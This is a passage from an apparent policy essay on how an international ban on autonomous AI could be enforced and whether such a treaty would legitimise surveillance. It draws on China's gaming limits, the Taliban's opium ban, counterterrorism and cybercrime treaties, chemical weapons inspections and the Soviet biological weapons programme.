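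The largest study of these limits, *No evidence that Chinese playtime mandates reduced heavy gaming* (Zendle, Flick and colleagues, *Nature Human Behaviour*, 2023), found no sign that the 2019 rules reduced heavy play. Heavy play meant more than four hours a day on six days of a week. The study used records from Unity, whose software many mobile games run on. The records covered more than 7 billion hours of play and around 2.4 billion Chinese player profiles between August 2019 and January 2020, according to GamesIndustry.biz's *Researchers find China's game time limits ineffective in reducing excessive play*.

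After the rules took effect, an account was 1.14 times as likely as before to show heavy play in any given week. Zendle and colleagues do not treat this as a real increase because they had decided in advance to ignore any effect smaller than 2.0. A further check that included the 2021 rules produced a similar result.

The records did not show players' ages, however, which weakens the result considerably. If minors held a fifth of the heavily used accounts and all of them obeyed, heavy play would fall by 20%. The government would have fully succeeded, but the drop would be too small to count in the study. It should still have been visible in so much data, unless adults were playing more at the same time.

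Studies of minors themselves reach the opposite conclusion about the 2021 rules. Wang's *Restricting Video Games in China* used nationally representative survey data and found that minors' daily gaming time fell sharply, though their school results and health did not improve. Zhou, Liao and colleagues' *High compliance and reduced online gaming time among Chinese adolescents* (2025) found less play among light and heavy gamers alike. Children may under-report play they know is illegal, which would exaggerate both results. But the 2021 rules probably did work on most children, because the limits were simpler and much stricter, and by then the companies could check names against a national identity system.

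China's limits on gaming by minors cost games companies very little. Tencent, the country's largest games company, said that under-16s brought in 2.6% of its gross game receipts in China in the spring of 2021. The policy also did not depend on authoritarian powers. South Korea, a democracy with its own system of online identity checks, barred under-16s from online games between midnight and 6 a.m. for about ten years from 2011.

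### The Taliban's opium ban

In April 2022, eight months after seizing power in Afghanistan, the Taliban banned growing opium poppies. At the time, the country produced around 80% of the world's illicit opium. The UN Office on Drugs and Crime (UNODC) estimates the crop each year, mainly from satellite images. The table draws on UNODC's *Afghanistan Opium Survey 2025* (2025), UN Information Service (2024), UN News' *Afghanistan* (2025), Global Issues' *Afghanistan opium production jumps fivefold as farmers find ways round Taliban ban* (2026) and a report on the 2026 survey by the Afghan news site Afghan Paper.

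| Year | Hectares under poppy | Opium produced (tonnes) | Farmers' income from opium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 232,000 | 6,200 | $1,360 million |
| 2023 | 10,800 | 333 | $110 million |
| 2024 | 12,800 | 433 | $260 million |
| 2025 | 10,200 | 296 | $134 million |
| 2026 | Over 43,000 | Just under 1,500 | $525 million |

A 95% fall in one year is far more than either Chinese ban achieved by any believable measure. The exact figures are disputed. The mapping company Alcis, which examines images of all the country's farmland, found 22,693 hectares of poppy in 2023 and 7,382 in 2024. USIP's *Understanding the Implications of the Taliban’s Opium Ban in Afghanistan* prefers these numbers because UNODC's images covered less than a fifth of arable land. Alcis's figures also show a collapse, though the ban took hold more slowly and got stricter in its second year.

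The Taliban have no filing system and little of the infrastructural power that Mann describes. They could still enforce their opium ban because a poppy field is easy to see from a road and stays in one place for months. The elected government before them failed to stop poppy growing for almost twenty years, although the United States spent roughly $9 billion fighting narcotics, and the crop reached a record in 2017. That comparison overstates the advantage of authoritarian rule, since the elected government did not control much of the countryside where poppies grew, and the Taliban were taxing the crop.

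Afghan farmers' income from opium fell by 92% in the first year of the Taliban's ban, according to the UN Information Service. Most switched to wheat, which earns too little to support a family with a small plot. Euronews' *Afghan farmers suffer heavy losses after Taliban ban opium poppy cultivation* (2025) reported that 85% of the families UNODC surveyed in the northern provinces could not replace the lost income. Larger landowners did better because they had stocks of opium to sell at much higher prices.

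Enforcement made breaking the ban more profitable. A kilogram of opium sold for less than $100 before 2022 and for $570 in 2025. In 2026 the planted area more than quadrupled, though it was still about four fifths below its level before the ban. UNODC blamed poverty for the rise and thought it was too early to tell whether it would last, according to ABC News' *UN reports a sharp rise in Afghanistan poppy cultivation* (2026). Farmers interviewed for Bjelica's *Afghan Opium Poppy Cultivation on the Rise* (2026) described debts, water shortages and poor returns from legal crops.

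The Taliban's interior ministry rejected the survey and said that cultivation was almost zero, according to Pajhwok Afghan News' *UNODC reports rise in opium poppy cultivation* (2026). That figure is hard to reconcile with the government's claim to have destroyed 22,000 hectares of poppies that year, because farmers must have planted them.

Some growers left the country, as the bitcoin miners did. Mansfield (2026) reports in *The return of the Golden Crescent?* that farmers from south-western Afghanistan are increasingly growing poppies in Pakistan and Iran, including on large irrigated plots in Iran's Sistan Balochistan province.

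### Campaigns and local officials

Authoritarian governments often enforce rules through campaigns, which are short, intense drives ordered from above. For a summit in November 2014, officials around Beijing closed factories and kept half the cars off the roads. The smog cleared, but it returned after the summit. The legal scholar Benjamin van Rooij found in *Implementation of Chinese Environmental Law* (2006) that such campaigns made enforcement stricter at first, but that the improvement was hard to sustain.

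Campaigns exist because routine enforcement depends on local officials, who may prefer not to enforce. *The Institutional Logic of Collusion among Local Governments in China* (2010), by the sociologist Xueguang Zhou, explains why punishing them harder can backfire. If inspectors find a violation in a township, the county officials who supervise the township look bad too. The more their careers depend on a good result, the more reason they have to help the township hide a bad one. Local governments in Hebei and Shandong that disabled pollution monitors acted on the same incentive.

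Some Afghan officials have also let farmers get around the opium ban. In 2025 a small opium trader in Ghor province told Foschini and Bjelica (2025, *The Fourth Year of the Opium Ban*) about an understanding with the district police chief, under which farmers harvested their opium and then told the police that they could destroy the spent plants and film themselves doing it. An elder in Helmand, in the south-west, said that a provincial police chief had protected his own tribe's fields until the Taliban's supreme leader heard of it and replaced him.

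When local forces will not act, a central government can send outsiders. A Taliban commander in Badakhshan, in north-eastern Afghanistan, said about 800 armed men had arrived from other provinces, many of whom did not speak the local language. About 200 of them went to two villages, where they arrested around thirty people but failed to destroy the poppies. Beijing's inspection teams have far more money and training, but they also struggle when the people who know where to look won't tell them.

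Enforcement campaigns also have to end. If inspectors came for one month a year, a firm could switch off its illegal agent for that month and keep eleven twelfths of the benefit. This matters less for data centers, which their owners cannot hide when inspectors come.

### Why some bans held

Farmers defied the Taliban's opium ban more in Badakhshan, in the north-east, than in Helmand, in the south-west. UNODC's figures show that poppy cultivation in Helmand, where many people support the Taliban and local officials were determined to enforce the ban, fell from 122,045 hectares in 2022 to 142 in 2023. Badakhshan was never a Taliban stronghold, and its commanders mostly sided with the farmers. By 2026 the north-east had about three quarters of the country's poppies. Terrain accounts for part of the difference, since many of Badakhshan's fields are far from any road. Higher prices do not explain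 it, because opium sold for less in the north-east than in the south-west in 2026, according to Afghan Paper.

| Ban | Who could see violations | Profit from violating | Interest of those enforcing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mining in China | Power companies and local governments | High | Sales of surplus electricity |
| Gaming in China, 2021 rules | The game platforms | Little | Small loss of revenue, large risk if they disobeyed |
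| Opium in Helmand | Anyone passing a field | Very high | Loyalty to the leadership |
| Opium in Badakhshan | Mostly local people | Very high | Loyalty to local farmers |

The bans worked best where the people who could see violations had little to gain from ignoring them. In Helmand, high profits gradually weakened the ban. By 2026, farmers there had concealed more than 90% of their poppy fields, according to Afghan Paper. Many of the fields are behind walls. Helmand farmers told Foschini and Bjelica that the authorities treat a walled plot of any size as part of a home, and that police need a court order to enter. Something like a search warrant requirement therefore limits even the Taliban's enforcement and protects a good deal of opium.

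### A data centre and an office computer

Suppose a company runs a data centre with 10,000 H100s outside a city in Inner Mongolia. The power company knows about the site, and so does the mayor, who offered cheap land to attract it. The 2021 mining ban suggests that if Beijing ordered the data centre to close, it would shut down within weeks. But under a ban on autonomous AI, it could stay open because it could legally run AI tools that aren't autonomous. Mining machines only mine, so officials enforcing the mining ban just had to find them. At the data centre, they would have to work out which jobs were illegal, and a mayor who wanted the investment might prefer that nobody looked closely.

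Beijing could bypass the mayor by posting its own inspectors at large sites, since there are few of them. The company would also struggle to scatter its chips as the bitcoin miners did, because chips that train a large model together need fast connections, while each mining machine can work alone in a farm building. A ban on large training runs would therefore probably hold better in China than the mining ban has, as long as the leadership kept paying attention. However, small groups of the same chips could still run agents.

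A clerk at a furniture exporter in Ningbo, China, might leave an AI agent running overnight to chase unpaid invoices. If the agent belongs to a large platform, officials could enforce a ban much as they enforced the gaming rules, by making the platform switch the agent off for every customer at once. The platform would lose more money than Tencent lost from the limits on children's gaming, so officials would have to watch it more closely.

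If the agent is an open-weight model on the firm's own computer, the case is more like opium poppies grown in a walled field in Helmand, because the agent is hard to detect from outside. The computer looks like any other in the building and uses less power than a kettle. The firm saves a salary, and its customers have no reason to complain. District officials have no reason to inspect the firm, since their promotions depend on growth and they may have subsidised such software a year earlier. A campaign might frighten the firm into deleting the agent, but the firm could reinstall it in an afternoon once the campaign ended.

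## Whether a treaty would legitimize surveillance

To find an AI agent on an exporter's office computer, a government would need more power to search private machines, and an international ban would give it a reason to take that power. A treaty could therefore spread surveillance even if Matthew Barnett is wrong that a lasting ban would need a police state.

### Four ways it could happen

Some governments already want to read their opponents' messages, and a treaty would give them legal cover. A minister could present a new power as an international duty rather than a choice. It would be good evidence of this if a government cited the treaty to justify a law that went far beyond the treaty's text, or to revive a bill that parliament had rejected before the treaty existed.

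A treaty could oblige other governments to pass intrusive laws they would rather avoid. To show this, researchers would need to find that countries with few AI chips and no earlier interest in the subject passed such laws soon after joining, while similar countries outside the treaty did not.

Treaties can also bring money, training and equipment. A poor dictatorship might receive forensic software for finding illegal AI agents and use it on journalists' phones. Delivery records and later court files could reveal such misuse.

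Governments might also criticise a country's police less once they needed its help enforcing the treaty. Researchers could count other governments' official protests about the police before and after the country joined. They would also have to check whether police abuses had fallen, since that would reduce protests too.

A wave of new laws after a treaty does not prove any of this, because governments might have passed the same laws without it.

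### Terrorism laws after 2001

The UN Security Council adopted Resolution 1373 on 28 September 2001, 17 days after the September 11 attacks. It required states to treat terrorist acts as serious crimes, deny support to terrorist groups and help one another with prosecutions. Mariner (2007) explains that the resolution was binding on every UN member because the Council adopted it under Chapter VII of the UN Charter. According to The American Prospect, all 192 members submitted reports, and almost all said they had changed their laws. Human Rights Watch's *In the Name of Security* (2012) found that more than 140 countries had passed or revised counterterrorism laws in the 11 years after the attacks. At least 51 had such laws beforehand.

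The resolution did not define terrorism. The Council offered a definition three years later but did not require states to use it, and IPI Global Observatory blames the lack of a binding definition for the misuse of terrorism laws against human-rights defenders and other activists. Ethiopia, for example, passed a broad terrorism law in 2009 and used it in 2012 to sentence the journalist Eskinder Nega to 18 years in prison. The prime minister, Meles Zenawi, defended the law by saying his government had copied it word for word from American, British and European ones. This is a fairly clear case of legal cover, though Meles relied more on other countries' laws than on the resolution itself to justify his own.

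According to the Institute for Advanced Study's *From a War on Terrorism to Global Security Law*, the UN Security Council spent at least five years encouraging states to share information on suspects without insisting that they respect human rights. Many states took its resolutions as permission to do things they might not otherwise have done. One of the essay's examples is Yemen, which set up a special counterterrorism police force. But Yemen had its own reasons to create one, since al-Qaeda had bombed an American warship in a Yemeni port in 2000.

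The resolution's effect is hard to separate from the effects of the attacks and American pressure. Governments were already passing about forty terrorism laws a year in the 1990s. Still, some countries copied their neighbours' laws even when they faced little terrorism, which suggests that international expectations had some influence.

### What the new laws did to civil liberties

*Counterterrorist Legislation and Respect for Civil Liberties* (Shor, Baccini and colleagues, 2017) measures what happened to civil liberties after countries passed counterterrorism laws. For each of 142 countries, it records whether the government adopted a law focused on terrorism in each year between 1976 and 2009, and how the government treated free expression, religion, assembly and movement the year after. It rates that treatment on a 13-point scale based on the US State Department's human-rights reports,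 and controls for terrorist attacks, unrest, war, wealth and the level of democracy.

Across all countries, a new law had no significant effect on the combined scale. But in countries with low to middling repression, it raised the odds of moving to the next-worse score by 58% to 126%, depending on the country's starting score. Most of the world's countries are in the middle of the scale, including Britain, Greece and Israel. The effect was not significant in the freest countries. In the harshest, such as China, Russia and Iran, the estimates mostly pointed towards less repression but were too uncertain to rely on. An earlier study led by Shor, which looked at abuses such as torture and political killings, also found harm in the same middle group.

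These results are limited as evidence about an AI ban. None of the four freedoms is privacy, so a democracy could have started reading everyone's email without its score changing. A country that already had the worst possible score could become more repressive without its score changing either. The study also counted all terrorism laws, regardless of what prompted them, and a government already planning a crackdown might pass such a law as a first step. The study supports the view that countries in the middle of the scale are most at risk from new security laws, but it cannot show how much of the harm came from Resolution 1373.

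### The rule on charities

The G7 countries created the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) in 1989 to fight money laundering. In October 2001 it also began issuing standards on terrorist financing. In one of them, now called Recommendation 8, it described non-profit organisations as particularly vulnerable to abuse by terrorists and told governments to review their laws on non-profits.

Governments take FATF standards seriously even though the standards are not a treaty. A country that falls short may end up on the "grey list", which makes foreign banks warier of dealing with it. *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows*, a 2021 IMF working paper, estimated that listing reduces capital inflows by 7.6% of GDP on average. A finance minister can therefore truthfully tell parliament that rejecting a new financial-crime law might be expensive.

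Turkey passed such a law in December 2020, a year after a critical FATF evaluation. The law's title referred to the financing of weapons of mass destruction, but it also let the interior minister suspend association staff facing terrorism charges. Turkey had been prosecuting large numbers of activists for terrorism since a failed coup in 2016, so the FATF probably provided a pretext rather than the motive. Privacy International's *Scrutinising the global counter-terrorism agenda* lists curbs on foreign funding for civil society groups among the wider harms of such policies.

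In 2016 the FATF corrected its rule by dropping the claim that non-profits in general are particularly vulnerable and telling governments to concentrate on the groups at real risk. When it put Turkey on the grey list in 2021, it also urged the government not to hinder legitimate charities. In 2023 it revised the rule again to say that measures should be proportionate and should not unduly disrupt legitimate charity work. Outside reviewers could therefore discourage misuse as well as cause it, but the first major revision took about 15 years.

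### The UN Convention against Cybercrime

The most recent test is the Convention against Cybercrime, which Russia first proposed. The UN General Assembly adopted it in December 2024, and it opened for signature in Hanoi on 25 October 2025. Walker and Oliveira (2024) write in *The final call* that many countries mainly wanted a wide scope for collecting electronic evidence, and got it.

The final text, reproduced in the European Commission's *Annex 3 to the Proposal for a Council Decision* (2025), obliges each party to give its police these powers:

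| Power | What police must be able to do | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Preservation | Order somebody to keep specified data | 90 days at a time, though a party may allow renewals |
| Production | Make people hand over specified data, and make service providers identify customers | The data must be in their possession or control |
| Search | Search computers, copy or remove data, and make people who understand the system help | Help must be reasonable |
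| Live traffic data | Record who is communicating with whom, and when | Specified communications only |
| Live content | Record what people say or write | Serious offences that each country chooses |

The treaty requires that police be able to use most of these powers to collect electronic evidence of any crime, including crimes committed without a computer. But police can use them only in a specific investigation, and the treaty does not require companies to keep everyone's records. It would have helped German police preserve an illegal ticket agent's traces once they had a suspect, but it would not have helped them work out which of millions of computers to search.

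Parties must also share electronic evidence of "serious crime", which means any offence with a maximum sentence of at least four years. If governments punished running autonomous AI that severely, the convention's rules on sharing evidence would automatically apply to it. The same rules cover some political offences, such as "propaganda against the state", which Vietnam punishes with five to twelve years in prison.

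Nineteen organisations objected to the treaty in Human Rights Watch's *Joint Statement on the Signing of the UN Convention on Cybercrime* (2025). They pointed out that many governments impose long sentences for peaceful protest, same-sex relationships or investigative journalism. They also objected that the treaty has no way to suspend a state that systematically abuses it. The Global Network Initiative's *GNI Statement on the UNCC ahead of the Signing Ceremony* (2025) calls the convention a "permission structure" for the surveillance of human-rights defenders abroad.

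The convention's safeguards require parties to carry it out consistently with human-rights law, apply the principle of proportionality, and provide for judicial or other independent review where appropriate. A country may also refuse to help with an investigation if it has substantial grounds to think that the real purpose is to punish somebody for political opinions, religion or ethnic origin. But each country provides its own independent review, so a Vietnamese dissident would depend on Vietnamese courts for protection.

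The convention's supporters also have a serious case. The Freedom Online Coalition's *FOC Joint Statement on the Adoption of the UN Convention Against Cybercrime* (2025) stresses that the safeguards are binding, and the coalition's member governments promise to monitor abuse. Iran forced votes on removing some of the human-rights protections and lost every vote. The legal scholar Nguyen Thanh Trung, in *Addressing the Criticisms against the United Nations Convention against Cybercrime*, argues that national cybercrime policy used to be "largely unwatched" but that a conference of the parties will now review how states apply the treaty. One party could also take another to the International Court of Justice.

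That last protection already looks weak. *The Much-Criticized UN Cybercrime Convention Could Get Worse* (Propp, 2026) reports that 96 countries had signed the convention by 4 December 2026, but only three had ratified it. It needs 40 ratifications to take effect, and the United States has not signed. The three that ratified it are Qatar, Azerbaijan and Vietnam, none of them a democracy. All three opted out of the clause on the International Court of Justice, according to *Verdrag van de Verenigde Naties tegen cybercriminaliteit* in Verdragenbank, a Dutch government database.

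The conference may not be much stricter. A review could draw attention to a country's failings, but Just Security's *The UN Cybercrime Convention* describes the planned process as cooperative rather than punitive. In January 2026, governments failed to agree on how far non-governmental groups could take part in the conference. *What Will a Supplementary Protocol to the UN Cybercrime Convention Achieve?* (Anjum and Abdalla, 2026) reports that some proposals would restrict even references to particular countries.

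They also describe proposals for a protocol that would add new crimes. China wants to criminalise the deliberate spread of false information using AI, and to make companies liable for providing technical support if they should have known that criminals were using it. Russia's list includes extremism, the criminal use of AI, and a catch-all for other harmful acts committed with computers. The European Union, Britain, Norway and New Zealand have urged restraint. No protocol is close to adoption, because at least 60 countries must join the convention before the parties can consider one. Each country could then decide whether to accept it.

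The obligation to pass new laws may matter most in developing countries, many of which lack these powers. Propp and Kennedy-Mayo (2025), in *From Budapest to Hanoi*, expect the convention to prompt legislation granting them, and count this as a benefit because police need such powers to catch fraudsters and hackers. The convention also encourages richer countries to provide training and modern police equipment. The treaty is not in force, so nobody can yet measure the effects of either provision.

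It is also too early to say whether the treaty will mute criticism of its members. *The Limits of Multilateral Legitimacy in the Age of Digital Repression*, by the Alliance for Vietnam's Democracy, objects to the UN's choice of Hanoi for the ceremony, given Vietnam's censorship. Rights groups also used the ceremony to publicise the government's crackdown on dissent and urged visiting delegations to condemn it. A count of how often those delegations' governments criticised Vietnam before and after the ceremony would be better evidence than the choice of city.

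### Inspecting chemical plants

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997 and has 193 members, regulates a common technology mainly through the monitoring of factories. For example, manufacturers now make plastics with phosgene, a First World War poison gas. Governments must declare any plant that makes more than 30 tonnes of it a year, and international inspectors can visit those that make more than 200. The inspectors may examine records and interview staff, but they have no reason to watch the people who buy the plastic.

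These inspections can also respect strict limits on searches. Under the American law that carries out the convention, officials need a warrant if a plant's owner refuses to let inspectors in. The convention also lets any member demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member's territory, and the other member has no right to refuse. No country has used this power, as *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* notes.

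The convention does reach individuals through the criminal laws its members must pass, and prosecutors can apply even these too broadly. American prosecutors used the U.S. law against Carol Anne Bond, a microbiologist in Pennsylvania who had smeared irritant chemicals on the mailbox and door handle of her husband's lover, giving the woman a small burn on her thumb. In 2014 the Supreme Court threw out the conviction because it did not believe Congress had meant a law on chemical weapons to cover a local quarrel. A country without independent courts might not have corrected the mistake.

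The Scher draft's rules for data centres resemble this system, with a limit of 16 H100-equivalents in place of the tonnage limits. They would also share its main weakness, which is that it relies on people to declare what they have. The police would have to find an undeclared agent on a home computer, just as they would have to find the secret laboratory of a cult like Aum Shinrikyo, which made nerve gas in Japan in the 1990s.

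### States that need no treaty

A strong objection to this worry is that the most repressive governments do not need a treaty to justify surveillance. China built its internet filter and real-name registration without one. Russia adopted a doctrine on controlling information in 2000, long before it proposed the cybercrime convention, according to Just Security. Just Security's *Human Rights at Risk in the Sprint Toward AI Sovereignty* warns that authoritarian governments' investments in their own AI systems could extend censorship and surveillance. No agreement requires those investments. If Beijing wanted to search every computer in Ningbo, a treaty might help it justify the search publicly but would change little else.

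Shor and colleagues' results fit this objection, since they found the clearest harm in the middle of the scale, where a government has some wish to repress its opponents but courts, newspapers or foreign donors still restrain it. A minister in such a country benefits from being able to say that the UN requires a new law. Democracies would have more to lose than China in absolute terms, but most have courts that can strike a law down, as the EU's highest court did with data retention.

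The objection is weaker for surveillance across borders. A government that watches its own citizens closely still cannot order a company in Warsaw to hand over an exile's messages. A treaty on sharing evidence lets it ask the Polish authorities for them. The authorities could refuse, but a busy official might not recognise a political case if the request described it as fraud or as running an illegal AI agent. The danger is smaller while the United States stays out of the treaty, because much of the data that foreign police want is stored there.

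The argument is also weaker for poor dictatorships, which may want to watch everybody but lack the means. Training and equipment could matter more to them than legal permission. A ban enforced in data centres would give them little of use, since inspecting chips does not teach anyone to break into a phone, but enforcing a ban that extended to home computers would require the skills to break into personal devices.

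### Limiting the harm

A treaty could define its crimes narrowly. OHCHR, the UN human rights office, has warned that governments frequently use overly broad cybercrime laws to restrict free expression. A limit of 10^24 operations leaves prosecutors little room to stretch the law, but autonomy is harder to define. If the law covered any system that somebody could easily make autonomous, as Aguirre's definition does, owning almost any capable chatbot might count as a crime. A government could then arrest a journalist for having widely used software. A narrower law might cover only programs that spend money or change files for more than an hour without a person's approval, but developers would soon evade it by writing agents that request approval just before the hour ends.

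Placing duties on facilities would protect ordinary users better than any choice of wording. Chip makers, data centres and cloud companies would have to keep records and admit inspectors, but the treaty would give no power to search homes. Protected channels for whistleblowers would fit this approach, and *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* considers them among the methods least open to abuse. The drawback, as with chip controls, is that people could still run downloaded models on their own machines.

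Outsiders could review how each government used its powers. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* suggests that an international judge, appointed with the host country's consent, might approve searches. It also proposes that a researcher's own government oversee any interview by foreign inspectors, to guard against misconduct. That would protect a Canadian researcher from bullying, but a Chinese researcher might be afraid to report a secret state project in front of a Chinese official. Review would also take time, and a suspect could wipe a disk in the meantime. A treaty could forbid opting out of an international court and cut abusive states off from shared evidence. But fewer authoritarian governments would then join, and China's participation matters more for a ban on autonomous AI than for the cybercrime convention.

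Expiry dates would force governments to justify surveillance powers again, but the American experience with such dates is discouraging. In 2001 Congress set 16 of the Patriot Act's surveillance provisions to expire at the end of 2005, but in 2006 it made 14 of them permanent. One of the other two, which the government had used to collect Americans' phone records in bulk, lasted until 2020. A treaty could avoid some of this danger by letting the powers lapse while the ban continued, but police might then lose the powers when they most needed them, because violators get harder to find as training gets cheaper.

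An expiry date on the powers would also restrain democracies more than authoritarian states, because Congress could vote against renewing them, whereas China's legislature would pass whatever the leadership wanted. Expiry could therefore increase the authoritarian advantage in enforcement.

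## Whether authoritarian governments would keep the ban themselves

A government with strong powers to police its citizens could still break the ban itself. Chinese police could raid every office in Ningbo to remove illegal AI agents while the army trained a banned system at a secret base. Foreign governments would notice the raids more easily than the base, and might take them as a sign of good faith.

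The powers that help an authoritarian government enforce the ban could also help it hide a secret AI project of its own. Such a project needs engineers, electricians, chip suppliers and guards. In a country with independent newspapers and courts, any of them can call a reporter and hope for some legal protection. A state that ties every phone to a name and can jail people for what they post has a better chance of preventing a leak. The Soviet Union had tens of thousands of people working on banned biological weapons, and about 16 years passed before one of the programme's senior scientists told the outside world.

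### The Soviet biological weapons programme

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans states from developing, producing or stockpiling germs and toxins as weapons. The treaty was weak because it did not allow inspections, according to *A Historical Review of Military Medical Strategies for Fighting Infectious Diseases*. The Soviet Union signed at once. Davis (1999) writes in *Nuclear blindness* that Soviet leaders did not believe the United States had given up its own germ weapons, and that they considered the treaty worthless.

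In 1973 and 1974 the Soviet Union set up Biopreparat, which posed as a civilian biotechnology organisation. Civilian work never made up much more than 15% of the activity at any of its 52 sites. Davis estimates that it employed at least 50,000 people at its height, though other estimates are 30,000 to 40,000. The Ministry of Defence probably employed another 15,000 at its own sites. At least nine sites could each make hundreds of tons of germs, including anthrax, plague and smallpox, and by 1985 the military had intercontinental missiles that could carry plague.

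In April 1979, maintenance staff at a military plant in Sverdlovsk failed to replace a vent filter, and anthrax spores drifted over the neighbourhoods downwind, killing at least 66 people. The secret police seized doctors' records and ordered the doctors to keep silent, according to Troianovski (2021), in *Soviets Denied Anthrax Lab Leak. Truth Came Out A Decade Later*. Officials blamed contaminated meat. A local health official and his colleagues spent months seizing and testing meat, though he later called the explanation "utter nonsense", according to the Northwest Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *Soviet anthrax leak revisited as source of covid-19 sought*.

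The first public report appeared that October in a Russian-language newspaper in West Germany with contacts among Soviet émigrés. *U.S. Intelligence on the Deadliest Modern Outbreak* (Wampler and Blanton, 2001) describes how American analysts then re-examined satellite images and signal intercepts from the spring. They found roadblocks and decontamination trucks around the plant, and found that the defence minister had visited the city.

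These clues were inconclusive. The CIA asked the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson to examine the evidence, and he doubted that there had been a leak, partly because an American professor living in Sverdlovsk had noticed nothing unusual. Washington had also accused Soviet allies of using a poison called "yellow rain" in Southeast Asia, and investigators including Meselson found that charge unsubstantiated. In 1988 Soviet scientists presented autopsy data at meetings in the United States, and Meselson called the meat story "completely plausible". The United States never made the formal complaint that the treaty allowed, according to Scientific American's *Time to Worry about Anthrax Again*.

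In October 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain and described the whole biological weapons system. The Soviet government, then led by Mikhail Gorbachev, its most open leader in decades, debated what to admit. *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990* (Hoffman, 2010) reproduces the papers from that debate. In January 1990 the foreign ministry proposed telling the West that Sverdlovsk was under investigation and exchanging some information. The defence minister objected that this would contradict everything the country had said before, and the foreign ministry backed down the next day. That August the foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, went into a meeting with his American counterpart with talking points that included "We have no biological weapons."

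British and American experts first visited Biopreparat in January 1991 and left more suspicious. Boris Yeltsin, who had been party chief in Sverdlovsk in 1979, became president of Russia and told George Bush in February 1992 that the accusations were true. Meselson's team went to Sverdlovsk that June. Its paper, *The Sverdlovsk anthrax outbreak of 1979* (1994), showed that most victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip running downwind from the plant. The team had tissue samples to study because two local pathologists had hidden them from the KGB.

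Soviet censorship therefore kept the outbreak disputed, though not secret. Other governments heard rumours within six months, had good evidence of the wider programme after ten years, and got an admission only after the Soviet Union had collapsed. Ten years before anyone could prove a violation would be enough time for an AI developer to build a banned system.

Sverdlovsk is a single case, but similar suspicions continue. In October 2026 the United States warned Russia that it was breaching its international health obligations by withholding details of a laboratory worker's death at a plague research centre in Siberia, according to Political Wire's *U.S. Escalates Pressure On Russia Over Siberia Lab Death* (2026). Nothing has been published that connects the death with weapons. The Washington Times (2025) reported that the US State Department also says nobody ever verified that China dismantled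 the offensive programme it ran until at least the late 1980s, though this is a rival government's judgment.

### Secret programmes in democracies

Officials in democracies have hidden prohibited weapons too. President Nixon ordered the destruction of American biological weapons in 1969 and of toxins in 1970, but CIA staff kept about 11 grams of shellfish toxin, enough to kill thousands of people, in a storeroom. The CIA found it in 1975, while a Senate committee was investigating the agency, and the senators held public hearings. The biological weapons treaty had taken effect only that March, so the staff had more clearly defied the president than breached the treaty.

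A closer parallel is a set of secret American projects that *The New York Times* revealed on 4 September 2001. Since 1997 the CIA had built and tested a copy of a Soviet germ bomblet, filled with a harmless substitute, and the Pentagon had assembled a small germ factory in Nevada from equipment anyone could buy. The government called this work defensive and therefore legal. Some officials and arms-control experts thought the bomblet broke the treaty.

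In 2000, scientists at a South Korean state laboratory enriched about 0.2 grams of uranium and violated the country's nuclear agreements by not declaring it to international inspectors. South Korea had a free press, but no journalist found out. The government confessed in 2004, after accepting stricter inspections that made discovery likely.

These programmes were tiny beside Biopreparat, and the American ones became public within about five years. But a democracy can also keep a very large programme secret. The Manhattan Project employed more than 100,000 people to build the atomic bomb, and the American public learned of it only when the first bomb fell on Japan. Stalin knew much earlier, because Soviet spies were working inside it. This was in wartime and newspapers cooperated, but a government that feared losing an AI race might ask for the same cooperation.

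Democratic governments can also leave a treaty openly. The Federation of American Scientists' *The State Department’s Compliance Report Plays the Blame Game* notes that the Trump administration withdrew from the Open Skies Treaty, which let members fly unarmed surveillance planes over one another's territory. An open exit harms other members less than a secret breach because they can respond at once.

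### What political scientists have found

One theory holds that democracies keep treaties better because courts can enforce them, voters can punish governments that break them, and activists can expose violations. Eric Neumayer tested part of this in *Do International Human Rights Treaties Improve Respect for Human Rights?* (2005), which compared many countries' human rights records before and after ratification. Ratification tended to help where a country was democratic or its citizens had strong links to international organisations. In autocracies with weak civil societies, it made no difference or was followed by worse records.

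Citizens have an obvious interest in enforcing human-rights treaties, which limit what their own government does to them, but few voters would notice if an army broke a ban on AI. In *International Law and State Behavior* (2000), Beth Simmons studied a more technical commitment: whether governments that had accepted an International Monetary Fund rule against currency restrictions kept to it. She found that compliance was associated with respect for the rule of law, but not with democracy itself. If that also holds for AI, an elected government with weak courts could be a poor treaty partner.

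Jana von Stein reanalysed the same data in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?* (2005). The IMF had encouraged countries to accept the rule once they were ready to follow it, so most of those that signed would have complied anyway. After von Stein corrected for this, much of the apparent effect of signing disappeared. Democracies could appear to comply better for the same reason, if they mostly sign treaties that require little of them. George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom had argued more broadly in 1996 that high compliance often shows only that a treaty requires little. A ban on autonomous AI would require a great deal, so past compliance rates probably overstate how well any government would keep it.

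Studies of nuclear weapons are closer to the AI case. In *Making It Personal* (2014), Christopher Way and Jessica Weeks suggested that earlier research had found little connection between regime type and the pursuit of nuclear weapons because it lumped all dictatorships together. They separated personal dictatorships, in which one leader dominates the party and the army, from those in which other officials can restrain the leader. The personal dictatorships were substantially more likely to seek nuclear weapons. By this measure, China would have looked safer under the collective leadership of the 2000s than it does under Xi Jinping.

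All this research has a serious weakness here because scholars can count only the breaches somebody has discovered. Suppose outsiders find 80% of breaches in democracies and 20% in autocracies. Scholars who counted eight in each group would conclude that regime type made no difference, when the true numbers were 10 and 40. A scholar compiling such data in 1985 would have had to list the Soviet biological weapons programme, the largest in history, as an unproven allegation.

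### Why inspection can be dangerous

Governments rarely agree to the obvious remedy, inspecting everyone, even though arms limits would save both sides the money they waste on arms races. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that the main obstacle is a trade-off between transparency and security. Inspections have to reveal enough to expose cheating, but the same information may show an enemy where and how to attack. A deal is possible only if some level of inspection would expose cheating without making the inspected country too vulnerable, and often no such level exists.

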